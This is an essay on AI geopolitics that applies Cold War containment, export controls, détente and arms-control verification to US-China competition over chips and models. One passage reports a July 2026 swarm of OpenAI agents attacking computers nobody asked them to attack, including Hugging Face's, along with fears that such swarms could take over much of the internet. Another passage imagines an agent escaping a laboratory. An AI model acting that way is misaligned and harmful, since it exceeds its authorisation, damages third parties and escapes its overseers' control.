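The people who designed a weapons facility still know how to build one after it is destroyed. Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of Iraq's best nuclear physicists, was in detention when Israel bombed Osirak. Saddam released him that autumn, and he went on to lead the secret enrichment effort. Israel has killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists, which probably slows the work, but their colleagues, students and documents remain. Syria had less expertise of its own to rebuild with because it had relied so much on North Korea.

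**Dispersal.** A programme that occupies one known building can be almost entirely destroyed in one night. Spreading it over many sites, or putting it under a mountain, makes it more expensive to run, but more of it will survive an attack. Dispersal also makes it harder for the attacker to estimate how long rebuilding will take, because that depends on what survived. American analysts misjudged China's main source of bomb material in 1964, and planners missed most of Iraq's sites in 1991.

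A government with the experts and money to rebuild its weapons programme may still decide not to. An attack may make it want a weapon more, but whether it acts on that also depends on how likely it is to be caught and what it would lose by continuing. After the 1981 attack on Osirak, Saddam put his scientists to work on a secret weapons programme. He still had many of them in the mid-1990s, but he did not restart the programme after 1991, with inspectors searching his facilities and sanctions restricting his income and imports.

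## Containment: restricting a rival and waiting

George Kennan designed containment for the Soviet Union, a rival that foreigners could not inspect and that the United States could not defeat without unacceptable losses. It was much stronger than the Iraq that inspections and sanctions disarmed in the 1990s, a small country that had just lost a war.

### Kennan's argument

In February 1946 the State Department wanted Kennan, then chargé d'affaires at the American embassy in Moscow, to explain a hostile speech by Stalin. He replied with a 5,000-word cable, the Long Telegram. In it, Kennan rejected the assumption that economic and diplomatic incentives would improve Soviet behaviour, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Containment* (2014) reprints the cable's main passages. Kennan made the case publicly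 in July 1947 in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article he signed "X". The cable and the article share roughly four premises.

1. Soviet leaders were patient. They believed capitalism would fall anyway, so they had no deadline and little reason to gamble.
2. They gave way to firm resistance. Argument would not move them, but they could retreat from superior force without panic, since they expected other chances.
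3. Their system had internal weaknesses. The population was exhausted, the economy was strong in heavy industry and backward in much else, and nobody knew whether the state could pass power smoothly from one leader to the next. Lenin's death had disrupted it for 15 years.
4. The West was much the stronger side, and would remain so if it kept its own societies healthy.

If all four held, time favoured the West. A Soviet government that could not expand would come under growing strain, which Kennan thought must end in "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He asked his readers to imagine the West holding firm for ten to fifteen years. The historian Kimmage (2024) notes in *Kennan's X Marks the Spot* that containment took more than four decades.

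Containment relies heavily on the premise that the rival is patient. A rival in a hurry might fight when blocked, which is why Kennan contrasted the Soviet leaders with Napoleon and Hitler. He also warned against bluster. American demands should leave Moscow a way to comply without losing too much prestige, because a humiliated government may refuse even when it knows it should give in.

### Lippmann's objection

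The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the X article in a newspaper series in the autumn of 1947, later collected as *The Cold War*. He called containment a "strategic monstrosity". Kennan had written of applying counter-force at "constantly shifting" points, and Lippmann objected that Moscow would choose those points, so the United States would have to be ready everywhere, with money and troops that Congress had not yet voted. American strength lay in industry, ships and aircraft, which were poorly suited to holding a line around Eurasia for decades.

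Washington would therefore need local allies to help contain the Soviet Union, many of them weak or unpopular governments. Lippmann expected these clients to drag the United States into their own quarrels, since abandoning one would look like appeasement. He also disliked that the policy relied so heavily on a forecast of Soviet decay, with no fallback if the forecast proved wrong. He preferred to negotiate the withdrawal of all foreign armies from Europe.

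Lippmann was largely right about the burden of containment. The United States lost more than 36,000 people in the Korean War and 58,000 in Vietnam, where it spent years defending the kind of client he had described. But the Soviet Union broke up, as Kennan had expected, 16 years after South Vietnam fell in 1975, which suggests that containment did not require holding every position.

### Kennan's complaint and his covert work

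Kennan came to agree with much of this. He had thought mainly of political and economic pressure, such as the Marshall Plan, which provided American aid to rebuild Western Europe. He regretted not stating the policy's geographic limits, according to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*. He later said he had cared about a few centres of industrial power, chiefly Britain, the Rhine valley and Japan. He had doubts about the military alliance in Europe, and in 1950 he argued against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb.

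Readers in 1947 could hardly have known this, since the article recommended "unalterable counter-force at every point" of Soviet encroachment. Kennan later took responsibility for the misreading and admitted that his wording "was at best ambiguous", as Carpenter recounts in *Excerpt from "American Diplomacy"*. In *Mr. "X" and Containment*, the historian Wright used Kennan's papers from the 1940s to argue that Kennan had been more willing to use military means than he remembered, and Kennan published an annoyed reply.

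Kennan's part in early covert operations also suggests that he wanted to do more than wait. In May 1948 his staff at the State Department proposed organised "political warfare", including committees of exiles and help for underground resistance in communist countries. The same staff drafted the study behind NSC 20/4, a directive aimed at pushing Soviet power back from Eastern Europe. In 1975 he told a Senate committee that the covert programme had not worked out as he had conceived it.

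Kennan probably saw no contradiction here. The X article had already argued that the United States could do more than block Soviet expansion, because it could also add to the strains inside the Soviet system. In his version of containment, outsiders increase the pressure and the rival's own society brings about the change. If the outsiders also arm the rival's opponents, the policy differs from rollback only in what the outsiders expect it to achieve.

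### CoCom

The technology embargo was a more ordinary form of pressure. In November 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses that they agreed not to sell to communist countries.

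CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the rules through its own customs service and courts. A member that wanted to sell a listed item asked the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States had some extra leverage because a 1951 law allowed it to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods.

The allies wanted a shorter list than Washington did, because they traded more with the East. They cut it nearly in half in 1954, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules that applied to China. By the late 1970s the United States itself was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

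The Soviet Union also got around the embargo. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines, which could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the controllers, and the sellers' paperwork falsely described the machines as simpler models. An insider exposed the deal years later. The sale may have done less damage than Congress believed, since Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived. Soviet spies obtained other technology. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer secretly working for France, handed over thousands of documents that revealed an organised Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology.

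The Soviet Union obtained American computer technology but did not catch up. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The planners saved some design work, but they made their industry dependent on following a company that kept improving its computers, and they neglected promising Soviet designs.

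Historians disagree about how much the embargo achieved. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), found little effect on Soviet growth or military strength. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is more favourable to a narrow embargo on military technology, which the allies would support when the United States led well. He thinks broader attempts to weaken the Soviet economy mostly failed because the allies would not join them. The embargo probably helped keep Soviet computing several years behind, but central planning and the decision to copy IBM would have held computing back anyway, and nobody has convincingly separated these causes. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994.

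### Suleyman's version

Suleyman was among the first prominent people in AI to borrow Kennan's term "containment". He made it the central idea of his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* and compared his programme directly with Kennan's in his 2024 essay. He mainly adopts the breadth of Kennan's effort, not its geopolitical aim.

Unlike Kennan, who expected his adversary to weaken if the West could hold it in place, Suleyman expects AI to keep improving and spreading. He argues that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and spreads, with nuclear weapons a partial exception at best. Europe, for example, had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 some fifty years later. He calls containment only a first step.

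The printing press is a weak precedent for advanced chips, though, because any competent metalworker could copy a press, while only a few companies can make the best AI chips. That bottleneck makes a more traditional kind of containment possible.

### Chip export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to compute. Its rules apply to American exporters and also to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence. This gives Washington more power than it had in CoCom, although it still needs Dutch and Japanese help to restrict chipmaking machines.

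The policy has changed direction several times:

- **October 2022.** The Biden administration required licences for the most advanced AI chips going to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, sold slightly weaker versions there until a second set of rules stopped it a year later.
- **January 2025.** Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
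- **December 2025.** President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, as ABC News recounts in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
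- **November 2026.** A new BIS rule restricted remote access, by which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres the chips they could not buy.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. That is low enough to matter, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of similar processing power to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

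As of December 2026, China cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips but can apply for some H200s. Congress may soon write the Blackwell ban into law. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten restrictions on chipmaking machines.

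These controls are only half of containment in Kennan's sense. They hold a rival back, but the officials behind them have not predicted that Chinese AI will decay. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the aim in 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Kennan also wanted policies as steady as the rival's own and demands that the rival could meet, but Washington has repeatedly reversed itself and has published no list of things China could do to get the chips.

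### Whether the controls hold

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed for much of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent.

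By early December the gap between American and Chinese models looked much wider. The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that no Chinese model was left in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

Part of this reversal came from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis had made its index harder at the end of October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 considers the new version a better measure because it gives more weight to long software and research tasks. That seems right, since the best models all score near the top of an easy test, which makes a real gap look small. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.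 Public rankings may also understate the American lead. 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic alone has three stronger models it has not released. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, however.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Chinese developers have trained models on chips they bought before the rules took effect, weaker chips they could still buy, rented chips and smuggled ones. The narrow gap in mid-2026 is only moderate evidence that restricting compute doesn't work, since the restriction was never very complete.

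Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the law.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Citing the New York Times, McGuire writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean owner took over and about three weeks after Washington tightened its rules. It had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any chips and that the Justice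 Department is investigating.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that reached China. McGuire, who favours stricter controls, calls this the most important open question. The number could be large. At a rough price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, a billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. But smuggling is expensive and unreliable, and a company that builds a very large data centre with smuggled chips cannot easily hide it or get the chips repaired.

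*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. The number of Chinese developers would matter a great deal to anyone trying to stop one dangerous laboratory. It matters less for containment, because chip controls apply to the whole country and many competitors have to share whatever chips get through.

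### What chips do not carry

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. To get those answers, the developer needs only an account, or many accounts under false names, so a chip embargo does not stop distillation.

In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It is uncertain how much this helped the companies. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quotes an American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

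The Soviet copies of IBM's computers suggest a limit to this method. A developer that learns from a rival's released model can learn only from what the rival has already finished. It can still end up close behind at lower cost, which may be enough for many purposes. If distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress, the gap should keep widening in 2027, because American companies have begun to restrict it. The gap measured in late 2026 was wider, which is consistent with this, but it is poor evidence because the test had changed.

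Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. No government can recall those copies. Early American releases, such as Meta's Llama models, gave Chinese developers useful material. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so a user in a third country could get fairly advanced AI from China regardless of US chip controls. If containment means stopping a rival from expanding, the spread of these models is a kind of expansion that chip controls only slow.

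China has meanwhile started to protect its own technology. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Until China adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

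The proposal suggests that Beijing thinks it has methods worth keeping from others, which is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies mainly copy. The evidence is weak, though, because the commerce ministry also said it aimed to prevent misuse, and a government might want such a list simply to have something to trade.

### Whether time favours the container

Kennan's third premise, about internal decay, is the hardest to transfer to AI. AI developers usually get better each year even if nobody sells them more chips, because they find more efficient methods.

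Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in the company's models' capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of unpublished models only if their training exceeded that threshold, so it would not have covered most of these models.

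Better methods can improve a model after its initial training on text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after that initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, so this is stronger evidence against measuring only the first stage than against restricting compute in general.

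Estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold and argues that the rate for developers catching up was 16-fold to 60-fold. A commenter objected that a few unusually wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of that result.

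These rates can be used to estimate roughly how long containment delays a rival. Suppose a contained developer has one eleventh of the leader's compute, the ratio Anthropic predicted for China and the United States under tighter controls. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the developer will have enough compute to match the leader's current capabilities after ln 11 / ln *g* years.

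| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to make up an elevenfold shortage |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 26 months |
| 6-fold | 16 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

This assumes that the contained developer learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does and gets no more chips. Secrecy would lengthen the delay, and smuggling or better Chinese chips would shorten it.

The leader would also keep improving. If both sides improve at the same rate, the contained developer stays the same number of months behind for as long as the restriction lasts. In this model, chip controls can preserve a lead for a long time, but they cannot keep any particular capability from the rival for more than about two years. They are therefore more useful to a government that fears a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage than to one that fears what any developer could do with a dangerous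 enough system.

The strongest argument that containment weakens a developer concerns research compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, most of which fail. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, a developer with the same labour as the leader but one eleventh of the research compute would progress at about a third of the leader's speed. As AI systems do more of the research, labour depends on chips as well. If both inputs were eleven times smaller, the developer would progress at one eleventh of the leader's speed and fall further behind every year. 祁 suspects that something like this has begun, with American models helping to build their successors. Despite the emphasis on algorithms, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

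Tadepalli's equation is a simplification that describes developers who have to discover everything for themselves. The strongest argument that restriction stops mattering starts from the fact that real developers can learn from others. Ideas spread through papers, job changes and theft, and the contained side can skip experiments that failed elsewhere. Embargoes also give the rival's own chipmakers a protected market, which Huawei and others have been using. The rival needs only one of these routes to work well, so the side restricting it has to keep closing all of them.

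Judging by the evidence from 2026, a contained developer probably falls further behind its rivals while also becoming more dangerous. Much the same happened to the Soviet Union. It had no atomic bomb when Kennan wrote the X article, but by the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 nuclear warheads and a stagnating economy. Containment succeeded partly because nobody started a nuclear war during those decades.

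Containment also assumes that both sides can wait, which is doubtful. Soviet leaders thought history was on their side, but a government that believes the first superintelligence will decide who dominates the world has a deadline. Cutting off its chip supply gives it more reason to hurry, or to consider seizing the chip factories in Taiwan. If the Chinese state mellowed as the Soviet one did, the change might take decades, whereas many AI researchers expect the decisive period to come within years.

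A government that restricts a rival's compute thus mostly gains months or a few years, and it needs a way to use that time. It could improve its own defences and safety methods, or offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits on both sides. That offer is worth most while the government is still ahead.

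## Détente: bargaining with a rival that remains a rival

In the early 1970s President Nixon and Henry Kissinger bargained with Moscow for limits on both sides. They did not expect the Soviet Union to collapse or become a friend. The two countries agreed on some rules while they went on aiming nuclear missiles at each other and arming opposite sides in wars in other countries.

### Hotlines and missile limits

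The first of these rules came before détente. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them.

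Later agreements were more specific about emergencies. In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to announce in advance any missile test aimed towards the other's territory.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. Although defences save lives, a country that could not block retaliation had little reason to strike first, and its rival did not need to keep adding missiles to get through.

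The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. Negotiators chose launchers because each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines. Neither side could tell from satellite images how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. The American stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet stock grew even faster.

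### Linkage

Kissinger could link issues because each side wanted something from the other. Moscow wanted grain, Western technology and lower American tariffs, and it feared that Washington would side with China against it. In return, Nixon wanted Soviet restraint in poorer countries and help ending the Vietnam War.

Others could also add links, as Congress did with a law that took effect in January 1975 and tied the lower tariffs to freer emigration for Soviet Jews. Quiet diplomacy had already helped raise Jewish emigration from 400 people in 1968 to nearly 35,000 in 1973. Moscow considered the public condition humiliating and cancelled the trade agreement, and only about 13,000 people left in 1975.

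The political rules were also vague. In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Basic Principles, which rejected attempts to gain "unilateral advantage". Kissinger then kept the Soviets out of the peace talks between Egypt and Israel, but the United States objected when the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola.

Angola damaged détente, and a war between Ethiopia and Somalia in 1977–78 damaged it further. The Soviets flew in weapons for Ethiopia, and Cuba sent more than 10,000 troops. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, wanted to delay a second SALT treaty in response. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought arms limits were too valuable to withhold as punishment. Vance had a point, because if the limits made the United States safer, withholding them would hurt the United States too.

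Carter signed SALT II in June 1979, but new Soviet missiles had already turned many senators against it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to set the treaty aside and restricted sales of grain and technology.

### Cover for Moscow, or a lower risk of war

Critics said détente gave Moscow cover to build missiles and expand in Africa while the West relaxed. They could have made a stronger case if they had known about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 Moscow signed a convention that banned such weapons but had no provision for inspections. It then secretly expanded the programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

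The Soviets also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation. They mostly kept to the SALT limits on launchers, which satellites could count, and cheated most seriously where nobody could check.

Defenders argue that the agreements reduced the risk of war. Ferguson credits the talks of the 1970s and 1980s with steadying the nuclear competition. That gives the talks of the 1970s too much credit, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Better evidence for the defenders is that both governments mostly observed SALT II's arms limits until 1986, even though the US Senate never approved the treaty and relations had worsened. Détente did little, however, to restrain Moscow in Africa.

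### What détente depended on

The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted that the other would survive, and under the ABM Treaty each left most of its own cities open to retaliation. Each could count the other's main weapons from outside its territory. Neither expected to win outright within a few years, so agreeing to arms limits did not mean giving up a victory that seemed within reach.

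AI meets these conditions less well. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage cannot be sure of surviving. Satellites can find data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are computing. The third condition is probably the most serious problem, because some developers expect AI to start rapidly improving itself. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a trailing country may welcome monitoring, while a leader that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to accept it. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last.

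### Ferguson's proposal and its critics

Ferguson argued in June 2026 that China should bargain now because it is behind and vulnerable. The case for the United States to bargain is less obvious, since it is ahead. One reason he gives is that a frightened China might take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make America's best chips. He also thinks the United States cannot afford an open-ended arms race. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and its war with Iran used up a large share of its stocks of some munitions.

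He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s. He also wants a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

The nuclear powers could restrict uranium and plutonium, which are hard to produce. A finished AI model is much easier to copy, and Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson's plan might therefore have to apply to later, stronger models. It would also require a large sacrifice from Chinese companies, which compete partly by publishing open-weight models.

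Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also start from the premise that China is behind, but they conclude that it would use an agreement to slow the leader down while secretly speeding up its own work. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and what they call an "extremely poor" Soviet record of compliance.

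They also consider verification "almost impossible", because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They would rather deny China chips and chipmaking tools, which does not require its consent. They cite estimates that the West's control of these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

Their best argument is that the two countries would enforce a treaty differently, and the Soviet biological weapons programme supports it. Their point about a model's many uses is weaker, because it only applies to treaties that restrict uses. A limit on the number of large data centres would apply whatever the models inside them were for. They also present smuggling despite export controls as a sign that nobody could enforce a treaty, but their own plan to deny China chips depends on enforcing those same controls.

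### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China committed in writing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The first round of the dialogue had just taken place, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round.

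Neither commitment limits what either country can build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline but lacks the detail of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, for example, it would be unclear whether Washington had promised to call Beijing.

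BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the November meeting in Shenzhen produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails", and Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement on human involvement.

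Spoken agreements like these can fail in the same way as the Basic Principles of 1972. The two governments had already endorsed "strategic stability" in May, but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found from their published accounts that they meant different things by it. In Shenzhen, Trump publicly opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

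Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, so it is pursuing containment and détente together. Kissinger would have linked the two, but the Trump administration has not publicly offered to relax the controls in exchange for limits on AI.

### The slowdown that company leaders proposed

Some of the pressure for limits now comes from the developers. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and called for a slowdown.

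Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

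His plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his options for that last part, from easiest to hardest:

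- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk also said development needed to slow down. The first part of the plan has made the most progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had given six people from the evaluator METR this access by mid-October. An industry-wide speed limit is harder because the companies compete for customers and investors, they may need government help to coordinate legally, and Trump has resisted the idea.

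Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War caps on missiles, which left each country able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because the two arsenals were roughly equal in 1972, whereas a speed limit in 2026 would apply while American companies were ahead. Amodei presents preserving that lead as an advantage of pacing, but Beijing might see the limit as a way to keep China behind.

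### Proving that something did not happen

A speed limit would also need verification, the problem that defeated the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites where the ground had shaken. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. Moscow also worried about spies among the inspectors.

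If there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. They could improve the odds by choosing the most suspicious sites, but neither three nor seven visits could prove that no test had taken place.

Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare and allow monitoring of any training run above a certain amount of compute. Data centres would keep records that are hard to alter without leaving traces, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips. To confirm compliance, inspectors would have to establish at least that

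- the lists include all the relevant chips, including smuggled ones and those in other countries
- developers have described their declared runs truthfully
- nobody has carried out a large run on undeclared chips, or divided one into pieces that each stay below the threshold.

Inspectors could never fully prove that a country had made no undeclared training runs, though finding one would prove a violation. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. On a rough estimate, about 30,000 of these chips could then complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. If a country had a million such chips, inspectors could account for 97 per cent of them and still miss enough for a secret run. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a cheater would need only 3,000 chips. A treaty might need the lower threshold, since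 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

More intrusive inspections would reduce the doubt but reveal more secrets. A detailed record of how a company used its chips could show a rival how the company trains its models. Cryptographic methods might make it possible to verify what a chip did without revealing the details. But Daley warns that AI will also make analysts better at inferring secrets from whatever they receive, so better detection can make governments less willing to allow access. Opponents at home can then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

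In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. They also distinguish inspections that check whether a civilian nuclear programme is really civilian from those that check whether rivals are keeping an arms treaty. Writers on AI often mix these up. Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work before a political opening appears. The joint experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, are a good precedent.

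The tools for verifying an AI agreement are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Lui (2026) describes two less drastic options in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Inspectors could check that chips only run permitted, finished models, which would support a complete pause on training. Or they could check that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue. It is also hard to separate running a model from training it, because in reinforcement learning a model generates a great many practice answers.

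Governments could instead limit something easy to count, as the SALT negotiators did. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor's blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres. Outsiders could check compliance fairly well from satellite images and power supplies. But like the SALT freeze on launchers, the cap would leave a gap, because developers could keep improving their methods on the chips they already had.

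Inspectors also cannot make anyone comply. Some proposals would have states attack the data centres of a country that broke the treaty, but others rely on each side's fear that if it broke the treaty, the other would stop complying too.

### Convincing a rival that it will survive

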